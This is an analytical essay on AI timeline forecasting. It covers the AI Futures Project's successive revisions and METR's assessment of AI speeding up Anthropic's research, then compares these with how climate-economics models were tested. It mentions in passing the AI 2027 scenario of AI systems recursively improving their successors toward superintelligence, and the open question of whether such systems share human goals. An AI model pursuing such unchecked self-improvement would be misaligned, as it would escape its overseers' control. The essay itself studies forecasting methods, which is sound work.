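Before August, the AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. The forecasters settled on that assumption because they think it makes the forecast more informative than one that guesses how likely various slowdowns are.

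Some evidence supports leaving politics out. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Cleo Nardo, 2026) compares the technical and political predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026. The technical predictions mostly held up and the political ones mostly didn't. But Nardo also argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so leaving politics out removes a growing part of the question.

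To get an ordinary forecast back, a reader has to supply two more numbers. Let s be the chance of a serious slowdown:

P(arrival) = (1 − s) · P(arrival if no slowdown) + s · P(arrival if slowdown)

If a slowdown has a 30% chance and would cut Halstead's 60% for January 2030 to 20%, the overall probability is 48%.

The calculation gets harder if fast progress itself makes a slowdown more likely. Governments have little reason to stop AI development that is going slowly, so a slowdown is most likely in the futures where AI would otherwise arrive soonest. A forecast conditional on no slowdown therefore probably has a fatter early tail than the real distribution of arrival dates. In November 2026, for example, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI could take over its own research in 2027, then called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier development. If anyone follows that advice, the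 forecast will have helped cause a slowdown that it assumed would not happen.

The condition also makes the forecast less useful for deciding whether to slow down, because that decision requires comparing the cases with and without a slowdown, and the published dates cover only the case without one. The forecasters say the August version of their model can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, which would supply part of the missing case.

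### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the result that changed these forecasts on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but paid no fee.

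METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

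That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) independently found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration, on three of four measures by April, and attributed it instead to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

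Readers can't check the most important steps. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it remained uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for the 80% figure are missing too.

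Some of the public evidence can be read another way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replotted the scores and found that they also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters for a forecast because a one-off jump doesn't repeat every year, though the growth after it would still be a large acceleration.

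The assessment also covers only tasks with clear answers. Naam reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. Benchmark scores could therefore have started rising twice as fast without useful research ability also improving twice as fast.

### How surprising 1.7x was

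Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's figures imply an acceleration of 1.7x due to AI alone. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9x to AI gives nearly the same number, 1.72x. The same calculation gives about 1.2x at the low end of METR's range and 2.6x at the high end.

In August, the project's most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7x or more in November. The obvious explanations are that its tail was too thin, that the forecasters had put its centre in the wrong place, or that they were unlucky.

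Bad luck is possible, since a good forecaster should see about one in every 25 events to which they gave 4%. But the odds are against it for anyone who already had some doubt about the model. Let w be the chance, before METR's report, that the model was badly wrong, and suppose that in that case an acceleration of at least 1.7x had a 30% chance. If METR's figure is right, the chance that the model was badly wrong becomes

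0.30 · w / (0.30 · w + 0.04 · (1 − w))

Someone who started with w at 20% should now put it at 65%. Someone who started at 5% should now be at 28%.

Other forecasters missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. If these errors were independent bad luck, some forecasts would have been too fast. The AI Futures Project fits the pattern less well, because in August it judged that real progress was only 70–90% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario.

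The case for a mistaken estimate is stronger. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay in the project's December 2025 forecast to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. Eleven months later, this speedup turned out to be much higher than the new model predicted.

The forecasters may also have underestimated today's uplift. Greenblatt calculates that the 4x uplift Anthropic's staff reported would speed up overall progress by about 1.75x, and Kokotajlo's 2x by only about 1.3x. In this case the undiscounted survey is closer to METR's new figure, although there were good reasons to discount the staff's reports.

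Cotra thinks the true uplift must be higher still. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, the required labour uplift is the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which raises her estimate to about 10x, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff now informally put it at about 12x.

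People inside Anthropic would have been less surprised. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of that version's indicators. The public wording is consistent with both 1.2x and 1.97x, but the forecasters' model treated anything above 1.7x as a remote possibility.

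Mowshowitz takes this further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement). He argues that anyone who made a major update had been wrong beforehand, since the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. By late September, Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.5x or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. The card came out after the August forecast, so the forecasters can't be faulted for missing it, but it does make METR's figure less of an outlier.

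A mistaken estimate is hard to distinguish from a thin tail here, because a forecaster who knows that an input is poorly measured should widen the distribution around it. In August, Kokotajlo instead made his final forecast slightly narrower than the model's because three methods had agreed. If the distribution had given a 15% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7x, METR's report would have been only a moderate surprise, even with the centre in the wrong place.

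METR's figure could also be too high, in which case the August distribution was less wrong than it looks. Suppose a forecaster started with a median of 1.25x and a 4% chance of anything above 1.7x. The forecaster then treats METR's result as a measurement of 1.7x with a 90% interval from 1.24x to 2.6x. If both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, combining them gives a median of about 1.4x. A forecaster who had started with a fatter tail would move further towards 1.7x. Treating 1.7x as exact discards the earlier evidence, which makes sense only if the forecaster now thinks the old distribution was worthless.

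Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the inputs and the equations but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. The simulations behind their February 2027 forecast come from the far tail of the old distribution, so the forecast depends on input combinations that the forecasters had considered least likely and had least reason to examine. In the typical simulation that matches the current acceleration, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Testing AI's research taste directly would help show whether the model reached 1.7x for the right reason.

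## Checking forecasts against what happened

METR's November figure tested the AI Futures Project's August forecast against an event that nobody could have used to build the forecast. Such tests are rare because modellers have to wait for the outcome. More often, they fit a model to past data, or hold back some of the data and check whether the model predicts it.

A good fit to past data shows only that the equations can reproduce what the modeller already knew. This is easy with enough adjustable parameters, since a polynomial with eleven coefficients can pass exactly through any eleven measurements taken at different times. A bad fit is more informative because it can rule a model out.

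Predicting data that was left out of the fit is harder. Epoch AI used this test to compare a straight line, a hyperbola and other curves for AI capabilities. A curve that fits noise usually does badly on it. But modellers have normally seen the left-out data before they choose their equations. The test also covers only conditions like those in the record, so data from before 2026 can't show what happens when AI does most AI research.

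A forecast published before the events cannot benefit from hindsight. One success is still weak evidence for a model, because a bad model can be lucky, and a forecast for 2030 that is right about 2026 has been tested only as far as 2026. The result also needs to be compared with other forecasts, such as those in the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the survey's respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best score was 81%. They also expected about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. A model with errors of this size would have done no better than the survey.

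### Economic growth and solar panels

Climate scientists test their models by hindcasting, which means starting a model in the past and comparing its output with what happened. In *Model confirmation in climate economics* (2016), the economists Antony Millner and Thomas McDermott argued that the economic parts of benefit-cost IAMs had mostly not been tested this way. They tested DICE's model of long-run growth by fitting it to earlier data and comparing its projections with later growth. They concluded that it "had questionable predictive power over the 20th century".

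Growth affects nearly everything else in DICE, including emissions, the income that warming can damage and how much richer later generations will be. Productivity growth was also the most influential input in the six-model comparison by Gillingham and colleagues. A defender of DICE could reply that nobody predicts a century of growth well, and that an error in growth matters less when comparing two policies because it affects both. This reply is weaker for the social cost of carbon, which is a single figure that changes with the growth path.

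One input to process-based IAMs, the cost of clean technology, takes only a decade to check. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and three colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020.

| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
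| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

Even a model at that upper limit would have ended the decade with solar power at almost three times its real cost.

Way and colleagues note that many models set a floor below which the cost of solar power could not fall, and many limited how quickly it could spread. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. In *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change*, Felix Creutzig and colleagues (2017) studied why models had also underestimated how much solar power countries would install, and found that fast technological learning and government support aimed specifically at solar had been crucial. Updating the starting cost doesn't fix a model that leaves these out, which helps explain why successive generations of models made the same mistake.

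### A damage estimate that depended on Uzbekistan

In April 2024, *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They compared changes in weather with changes in income in more than 1,600 regions over 40 years, and estimated that by about 2050 world income would be 19% lower than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions. The likely range was 11% to 29%. With high emissions, they estimated a loss of about 62% by 2100.

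In August 2025 Nature published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who had repeated the analysis while leaving out one country at a time. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. Uzbekistan's economic data were inaccurate for 1995 to 1999, and the extreme swings in its recorded output had strongly affected the estimate for the whole world. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the stated range was too narrow because neighbouring regions have similar weather and economic shocks and so aren't independent observations.

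Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and allowed for these similarities. Their central estimate for 2050 changed little, to 17%, but the range widened to 6–31%. The probability that damages would differ between high and low emissions by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. They judged the changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

Leaving out part of the data revealed the dependence on one country, which a good overall fit to 1,600 regions had hidden. Forecasters can't run this test on the doubling time of coding uplift, because that estimate rests mainly on two surveys at Anthropic, and removing either one leaves no trend to extrapolate.

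### Old AI models and new data

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, built in 2023, predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and updating those inputs without changing the equations brings the date forward by roughly a decade, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The blogger Scott Alexander checked each input in a retrospective, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He says Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, but far off on algorithms, whose efficiency grew by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Over five years, 30% a year makes software 3.7 times as efficient, and 200% makes it 243 times as efficient. The difference is about six doublings, or more than four and a half years of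 growth at Cotra's rate of roughly 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year.

Alexander traces the error to a single study, which measured how the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell over the years. Researchers had already found the easy improvements on that task, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve. The solar modellers made a similar mistake when they assumed that a young technology would improve slowly. Davidson's model was easier to fix because its users only had to change some numbers.

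The comparison confirms two inputs and refutes a third, but the new date does not count as a success for the model. Nobody yet knows whether human-level AI will arrive in the early 2030s, and the step from effective compute to automated tasks remains as untested as it was in 2023.

GATE's default run reportedly has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Growth has recently been about 3% a year. Output doubles in 23 years at that rate, but would double in a little over three at 23%. There is no sign in 2026 that growth will jump that much next year.

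Epoch AI presents GATE as a tool for exploring scenarios and advises users to trust its general patterns more than its exact figures. That advice is reasonable because the model assumes a benevolent planner who can direct the whole world's savings into chips as soon as automation is expected to pay for them. Real investors disagree about the future and can't coordinate like that, so the 23% figure is closer to a calculation of the planner's choices than to a forecast.

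But the guidance also makes GATE harder to test. One of GATE's general patterns is that investment surges well before AI can do most work, and companies have built data centres on a huge scale. Extending the trend in AI spending would have led to the same prediction, so the match gives little support to GATE in particular.

### How the AI 2027 scorecard works

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, and its forecasters have graded them twice this year. For each measure they estimate a pace multiplier, in which 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In the simplest case,

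pace = progress made ÷ progress predicted for the same period

The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year when the scenario had predicted $18 billion for the leading company.

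In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, they averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the fifteen predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their choice was reasonable because the main uncertainty in their forecasts is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

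The result also depends on which version of the forecast is checked. METR's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model. But the forecasters' originally published graph showed a different curve, drawn in error, and the time horizons were growing only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

By August the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions it counted. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had scored badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it lacked data.

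Dividing the scenario's timeline by the observed pace gives a new date. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, this would take 23 months and happen in March 2027. At 70%, it would take 30 months and happen in October. The calculation assumes that the pace stays the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this in February because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Allowing for that slower growth moved the start of takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028.

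### What the percentage leaves out

The percentage covers only predictions with numbers. The August assessment lists other predictions that look wrong, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The scenario's company can also protect itself against professional criminals and disloyal employees by then, but the assessment describes it as doubtful that real leading companies can. The scenario's claims about whether its AI systems share human goals are even harder to grade, because no measurement settles them.

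The scorecard includes coding and research uplift, but that score is easy to misread. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and had scored only 17% in February, while benchmarks and data centres raised the average. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that most of the shortfall came from lowering their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start in April 2025.

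The measured pace of progress depends on which starting estimate is used. Suppose forecasters believed in 2025 that uplift was 1.20x and would rise to 1.50x. They now think it started at 1.05x and has reached 1.25x. That is a gain of 0.20 out of the predicted 0.30, or 67% of the predicted pace. Measured from the original estimate of 1.20x, the gain is only 0.05, or 17%. The first calculation measures the error in predicted growth, while the second also includes the error in the 2025 estimate. Both errors matter for a forecast that starts from today's uplift.

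In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that METR's estimate put AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of the scenario. Within nine months, the scorecard's weakest measure of capability had become one of its strongest, under a related definition. Neither figure was directly observed, and Lifland describes the February one as an educated guess. The other very weak measure was public interest in AI. The forecasters had chosen a survey that showed no change, and they now wonder whether they picked the wrong one.

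The larger omission is takeoff itself, since everything graded so far happened before the year when, in the scenario, AI systems doing research improve their own successors until they reach superintelligence. A forecaster who expected steady progress in coding followed by a long plateau could have made many of the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. Second Thoughts similarly argues that fast-takeoff and slower views make similar predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagrees and expects useful evidence before then, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation.

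The scorecard doesn't test the forecasters' model directly either. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the timeline and takeoff models mainly set out the team's reasoning. Changing the scenario to fit them would have required a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, but it had moved later by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

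A pace of 70–90% is good compared with other forecasts. Most of the forecasters Todd scored expected too little progress, though the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His own March 2025 projections of where trends would lead by the end of 2026 also proved too slow.

### Five sets of forecasts

The next table gives the forecasters' own medians, after any adjustments they made to the model's output. Their April 2025 forecast was for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). In later posts, they treat the "AGI" of the earlier forecasts as equivalent to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

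| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder 2028; TED-AI 2028 | Superhuman coder 2030; TED-AI 2031 | – |
| December 2025 | AC late 2029; TED-AI December 2030 | AC mid-2032; TED-AI January 2035 | – |
| April 2026 | AC mid-2028; TED-AI about mid-2029 | AC mid-2030; TED-AI about mid-2033 | – |
| August 2026 | AC November 2027; TED-AI November 2028 | AC January 2030 | AC January 2029 |
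| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 | SAR probably in 2027 |

The TED-AI dates in the December row come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). Those in the April 2026 row apply the shift of about a year and a half that the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports. A reader took Kokotajlo's August date for TED-AI from the project's website. In November the forecasters emphasised a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

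Kokotajlo's date for TED-AI moved more than two years later and then about two years earlier, ending near where it had started. His forecasts had changed far more in previous years. According to the project's reconstruction, his median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

News reports made the December revision look larger than it was. In a note later added to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The median falls after the most likely year because the arrival date could be decades later than that year but only a few years earlier. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median. Some also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's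 inputs.

### What caused each revision

When a forecast changes, a modeller can separate the effect of new data from the effect of new equations by first running the old equations on the new data. The difference from the old forecast is due to the data, and any further change after switching to the new equations is due to the equations. The size of each effect can depend on which change is made first, because the new data may matter more in one model than in the other.

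In December 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder moved three to five years later, depending on which version of the old model is used for comparison. Most of the shift came from changes to the model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to the new model having AI speed up research less before it fully automates coding. In the old equations, if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even as ideas got harder to find.

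Time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the old model predicted. This was the clearest effect of new evidence, and it accounts for only 0.6 of the five years. The forecasters' own medians for the coding milestone moved back by only about one to two and a half years, although this comparison is inexact because the milestone changed.

New evidence played a much larger part in April 2026. METR had revised its set of tasks and measured three more AI models, and time horizons were still growing quickly. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from five and a half months to four, which shortens the wait for a given number of doublings by 27%. He also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Evidence prompted this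 second change, but the new threshold is his judgement rather than a measurement.

In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder moved forward by roughly half a year. The causes of this change are harder to separate because adding uplift and revenue to the model meant using new data from surveys and company accounts. The forecasters also fixed an assumption that AI was not yet affecting the pace of progress. Once AI speeds up research, part of the recent trend comes from its help, and a model that counts that help again predicts dates that are too early.

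November's revision followed mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, since the forecasters had not yet changed the model's equations or input distributions.

### Healthy updating or a loose model

We should expect people who follow the evidence in a fast-moving field to revise their forecasts often. The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, and have published their reasons. In December Kokotajlo also listed in advance what would change his mind. He wrote that he would expect earlier dates if benchmark trends continued at the same pace, although he thought a slowdown was more likely. The trends continued, and in April he moved his dates earlier.

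In his December post, however, he said he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected to revise in that direction within a few months. This breaks a rule of good updating. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test of whether someone revises too much. If p is the probability of an event, then for a forecaster who updates correctly,

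average total of (change in p)² = average fall in p · (1 − p)

Once the answer is known, the forecast probability p is 0 or 1, so p · (1 − p) is zero. A forecaster who starts at 25% should therefore expect the squared changes in their forecast to add up to 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, by the time the question is settled. Moving from 25% to 50%, back to 25% and up to 50% again already reaches that total, yet the forecast ends at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

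A reader of the AI Futures Project post reported that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 was 25% in the spring and 23% in August. If it is now 50%, the squared changes add up to about 0.07, well within the expected total. One sequence of forecasts is weak evidence, because the rule holds on average over many questions. But the forecasters publish whole distributions, so after a few more years anyone could apply the rule to dozens of dates and milestones.

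The opposing view is that the model constrains its authors so little that they can fit it to whatever they currently believe. Kokotajlo's change to the required time horizon supports this. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* inferred that the general impressiveness of new AI models had a fairly large influence on the forecasts, and was told this was basically correct. Impressiveness isn't an input to the model, so it can affect the result only when someone chooses the inputs or makes a final adjustment.

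The longer history counts against this view, because the forecasters did change their dates in response to the models. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the first model gave earlier dates than he expected. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to that model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. It returned to 2035 in November, when he saw results from the new model. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had mostly followed the model, although his intuition favoured earlier dates.

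The weakness is in the models the forecasters followed. Each new version moved the date by years, and they adopted it because its equations seemed more realistic, before it had predicted anything. They were right to correct the old model's errors. But in August 2026 the new model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR estimated in November, and its authors are now looking for errors in it too. So the December revision is better evidence of how uncertain the equations are than of when AI will automate coding.

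The November forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, but only if no government or company has deliberately slowed AI development, because the forecast assumes none will. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by then, all the forecasters will have been wrong about something they called likely.

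## Deciding whether a weak model is better than none

A forecast that shifts by years with each revision might still be the best guide available, or it might be worse than admitting that nobody knows. In 2013 Pindyck called IAMs "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", and two years later he said that verdict was generous.

Pindyck accepts some uses of models and thinks the early IAMs helped economists see how emissions, warming and income affect one another. In his view, a model can describe those relationships consistently without producing reliable numbers. He sees harm when a government uses the numbers, because officials trust a computed figure more than the same figure offered as one economist's opinion. He also thinks the model contributes little to the estimate, since the discount rate accounts for most of the gap between Nordhaus's $11 a tonne and the more than $200 that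 Stern's results implied.

### Asking experts about catastrophes

Pindyck's alternative starts from very large losses and ignores their causes. Losing 20% of world output is equally bad whether warming is extreme or moderate warming does extreme damage, so nobody has to specify a climate sensitivity or a damage function. In his 2015 example, climate change has a 20% chance of cutting output by 10% in 50 years' time, a 10% chance of cutting it by 30% and a 5% chance of cutting it by 50%. The expected loss is

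0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5%

Experts supply these probabilities and also estimate how far emissions must fall to remove the danger. Then

average social cost of carbon = present value of losses avoided / tonnes of emissions avoided

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) gives an example with a 4% discount rate. If emissions fall by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, the world avoids every outcome that would cost 20% of output or more. Dividing the $89 trillion benefit by the emissions reduction of 1.1 trillion tonnes gives $81 a tonne.

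Raising the discount rate from 2.5% to 6% makes the benefit 27 times smaller but lowers the cost per tonne only from $121 to $65, because Pindyck discounts future tonnes as well as future losses. The discount rate matters less than in DICE partly because Pindyck calculates an average over a permanent programme of emissions cuts, whereas DICE calculates the damage from one more tonne. The American government's figure of about $40 is also for one more tonne, so when Pindyck compares his figure with it, he is comparing two different quantities.

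In 2016 Pindyck emailed 6,833 researchers who had published highly cited work on climate change. About 1,000 replied, and about 600 gave usable answers. The survey asked how likely climate change was to cut world output in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and what emissions growth rate would prevent a 20% loss. After dropping outliers, Pindyck fitted three probability curves to the answers.

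| Respondents | Average social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| All | $209–295 |
| Those fairly confident in their probabilities | $108–138 |
| The same, with more outliers removed | $67–86 |

The range in each row comes from which of the three curves is used, though all three fit the answers about equally well. Pindyck writes that whether the right figure is closer to $80 or $200 "depends on one's view of expertise", and he leaves that judgment to the reader.

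Pindyck's survey mostly shifts the arbitrary judgement from one modeller to several hundred people, which at least reveals how much they disagree. Even with the discount rate fixed at 3%, about a third of individual answers implied less than $100 a tonne and a few implied more than $1,000. Pindyck still had to decide who counts as an expert, which curve to fit and how large a loss is catastrophic. He also lets experts base their opinions on IAMs, and those who do so bring the disputed damage function back into the answer without anyone being able to see it.

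Pindyck acknowledges other weaknesses. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and some may have exaggerated the danger. Some climate scientists may not have known what economists include in output. He recommends interviews, in which a researcher could catch such misunderstandings.

The focus on catastrophes is a judgement too. In one of his examples, ruling out catastrophic outcomes lowers the social cost of carbon from $124 to $55, so even there ordinary damage accounts for over 40% of the total.

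### The case for keeping the model

Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, reply that a government can't avoid choosing a number. In 2006 the American agency that sets fuel economy standards didn't assign a value to lower carbon dioxide emissions because it considered the estimates too uncertain, which had the same effect in its calculation as a value of zero. A federal court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of a published estimate of $14 and a low value of zero, a choice at least as arbitrary as anything in DICE.

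Needing a number doesn't by itself justify using an IAM. Metcalf and Stock therefore compare the alternatives by asking whether each uses the best science, lets outsiders repeat the calculation and experts review it, helps researchers decide what to study next, and can withstand lawsuits and political pressure. They find that an expert panel does badly on several of these tests. Nobody can rerun its deliberations, and whoever appoints the members usually tries to balance their views.

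Metcalf and Stock's harshest objection, that courts would see a panel of experts as arbitrary if its members couldn't use IAMs, is less convincing, because Pindyck had already written that experts could draw on them. They have a better answer to his claim that the choice of model hardly matters, which is that FUND gives consistently lower damages than the other two models the government used, even with the same discount rate and economic scenario.

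Weyant argues that much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete science rather than from any particular way of building models. Pindyck's survey supports this, since the experts disagreed widely even though they weren't given a model. Mistakes are also harder to find in a survey than in a model, because an expert's estimate of 20% comes with no steps to check. Metcalf and Stock want the official figure to come from a regular process of review and revision, because they expect any single estimate to become outdated.

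As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose keeping the IAM and using expert opinion to set its inputs. This spreads the judgement over many people and keeps the calculation open to inspection, but it doesn't answer Pindyck's objection that nobody knows the right equations.

### Whether to publish a flawed AI forecast

The dispute over *AI 2027* was similar. titotal objects to presenting "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research and to people basing life decisions on them, but not to building them as an intellectual exercise. titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual reasons for its equations or evidence that it fits existing data before anyone acts on it, and argues that the *AI 2027* model had neither.

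Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended publishing the model, arguing that it was the "least bad" one available and that publication showed readers where the dates came from and let others criticise or improve it. He also thought that no model could include every important influence on AI progress and have data for all of them, so some inputs had to be guesses. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that its demand for a close fit to past data sometimes goes too far.

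Other defenders argued that people who ignore a flawed forecast are still relying on some forecast. Someone who saves for retirement as usual is betting that AI won't upend the economy soon, probably without having examined that assumption. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The defenders replied that such plans may not exist in AI policy, because the best career or law if takeoff is five years away can be a poor choice if it is thirty years away.

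How good the forecast must be depends on the decision. If a precaution costs c and saves B when AI arrives early, it is worth taking when

probability of early arrival > c / B

Corrections to the *AI 2027* model lowered Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A precaution that costs a tenth of what it would save is worth taking if the probability is above 10%, so it looked worthwhile both before and after the corrections. One that costs 40% of what it would save looked worthwhile only before them. A weak model can support the first decision but not the second. Even the first depends on the true probability being above 10%, and titotal's critique doesn't give a probability to compare with Lifland's.

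Critics also gave examples of formal models that did harm. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Politicians in Europe used the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* to justify austerity before other economists found a spreadsheet error in it. The second example also supports using formal models, because the economists could find the error only by examining the calculation. But by the time they found it, governments had been citing the result for years.

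A similar delay affected *AI 2027*. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and titotal's critique appeared about two and a half months after publication. An advantage of an explicit model is that it can be corrected, but the corrections protect only readers who wait for them or hear about them later.

### Surveys, markets and trend lines

Someone who rejects the models still needs another way to estimate dates, such as when AI will match people at most work.

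In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in two ways when machines would outperform people. The combined answer gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. Readers who see only one of the dates can't tell how much the answer depends on the wording, or whether the researchers expected slow progress in software, in robotics or in something else.

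Those dates are now mainly of historical interest. More recent surveys tend to cover benchmark scores and revenue over the next year or so, which makes the forecasts easier to grade. Most of the forecasters Todd scored had underestimated progress.

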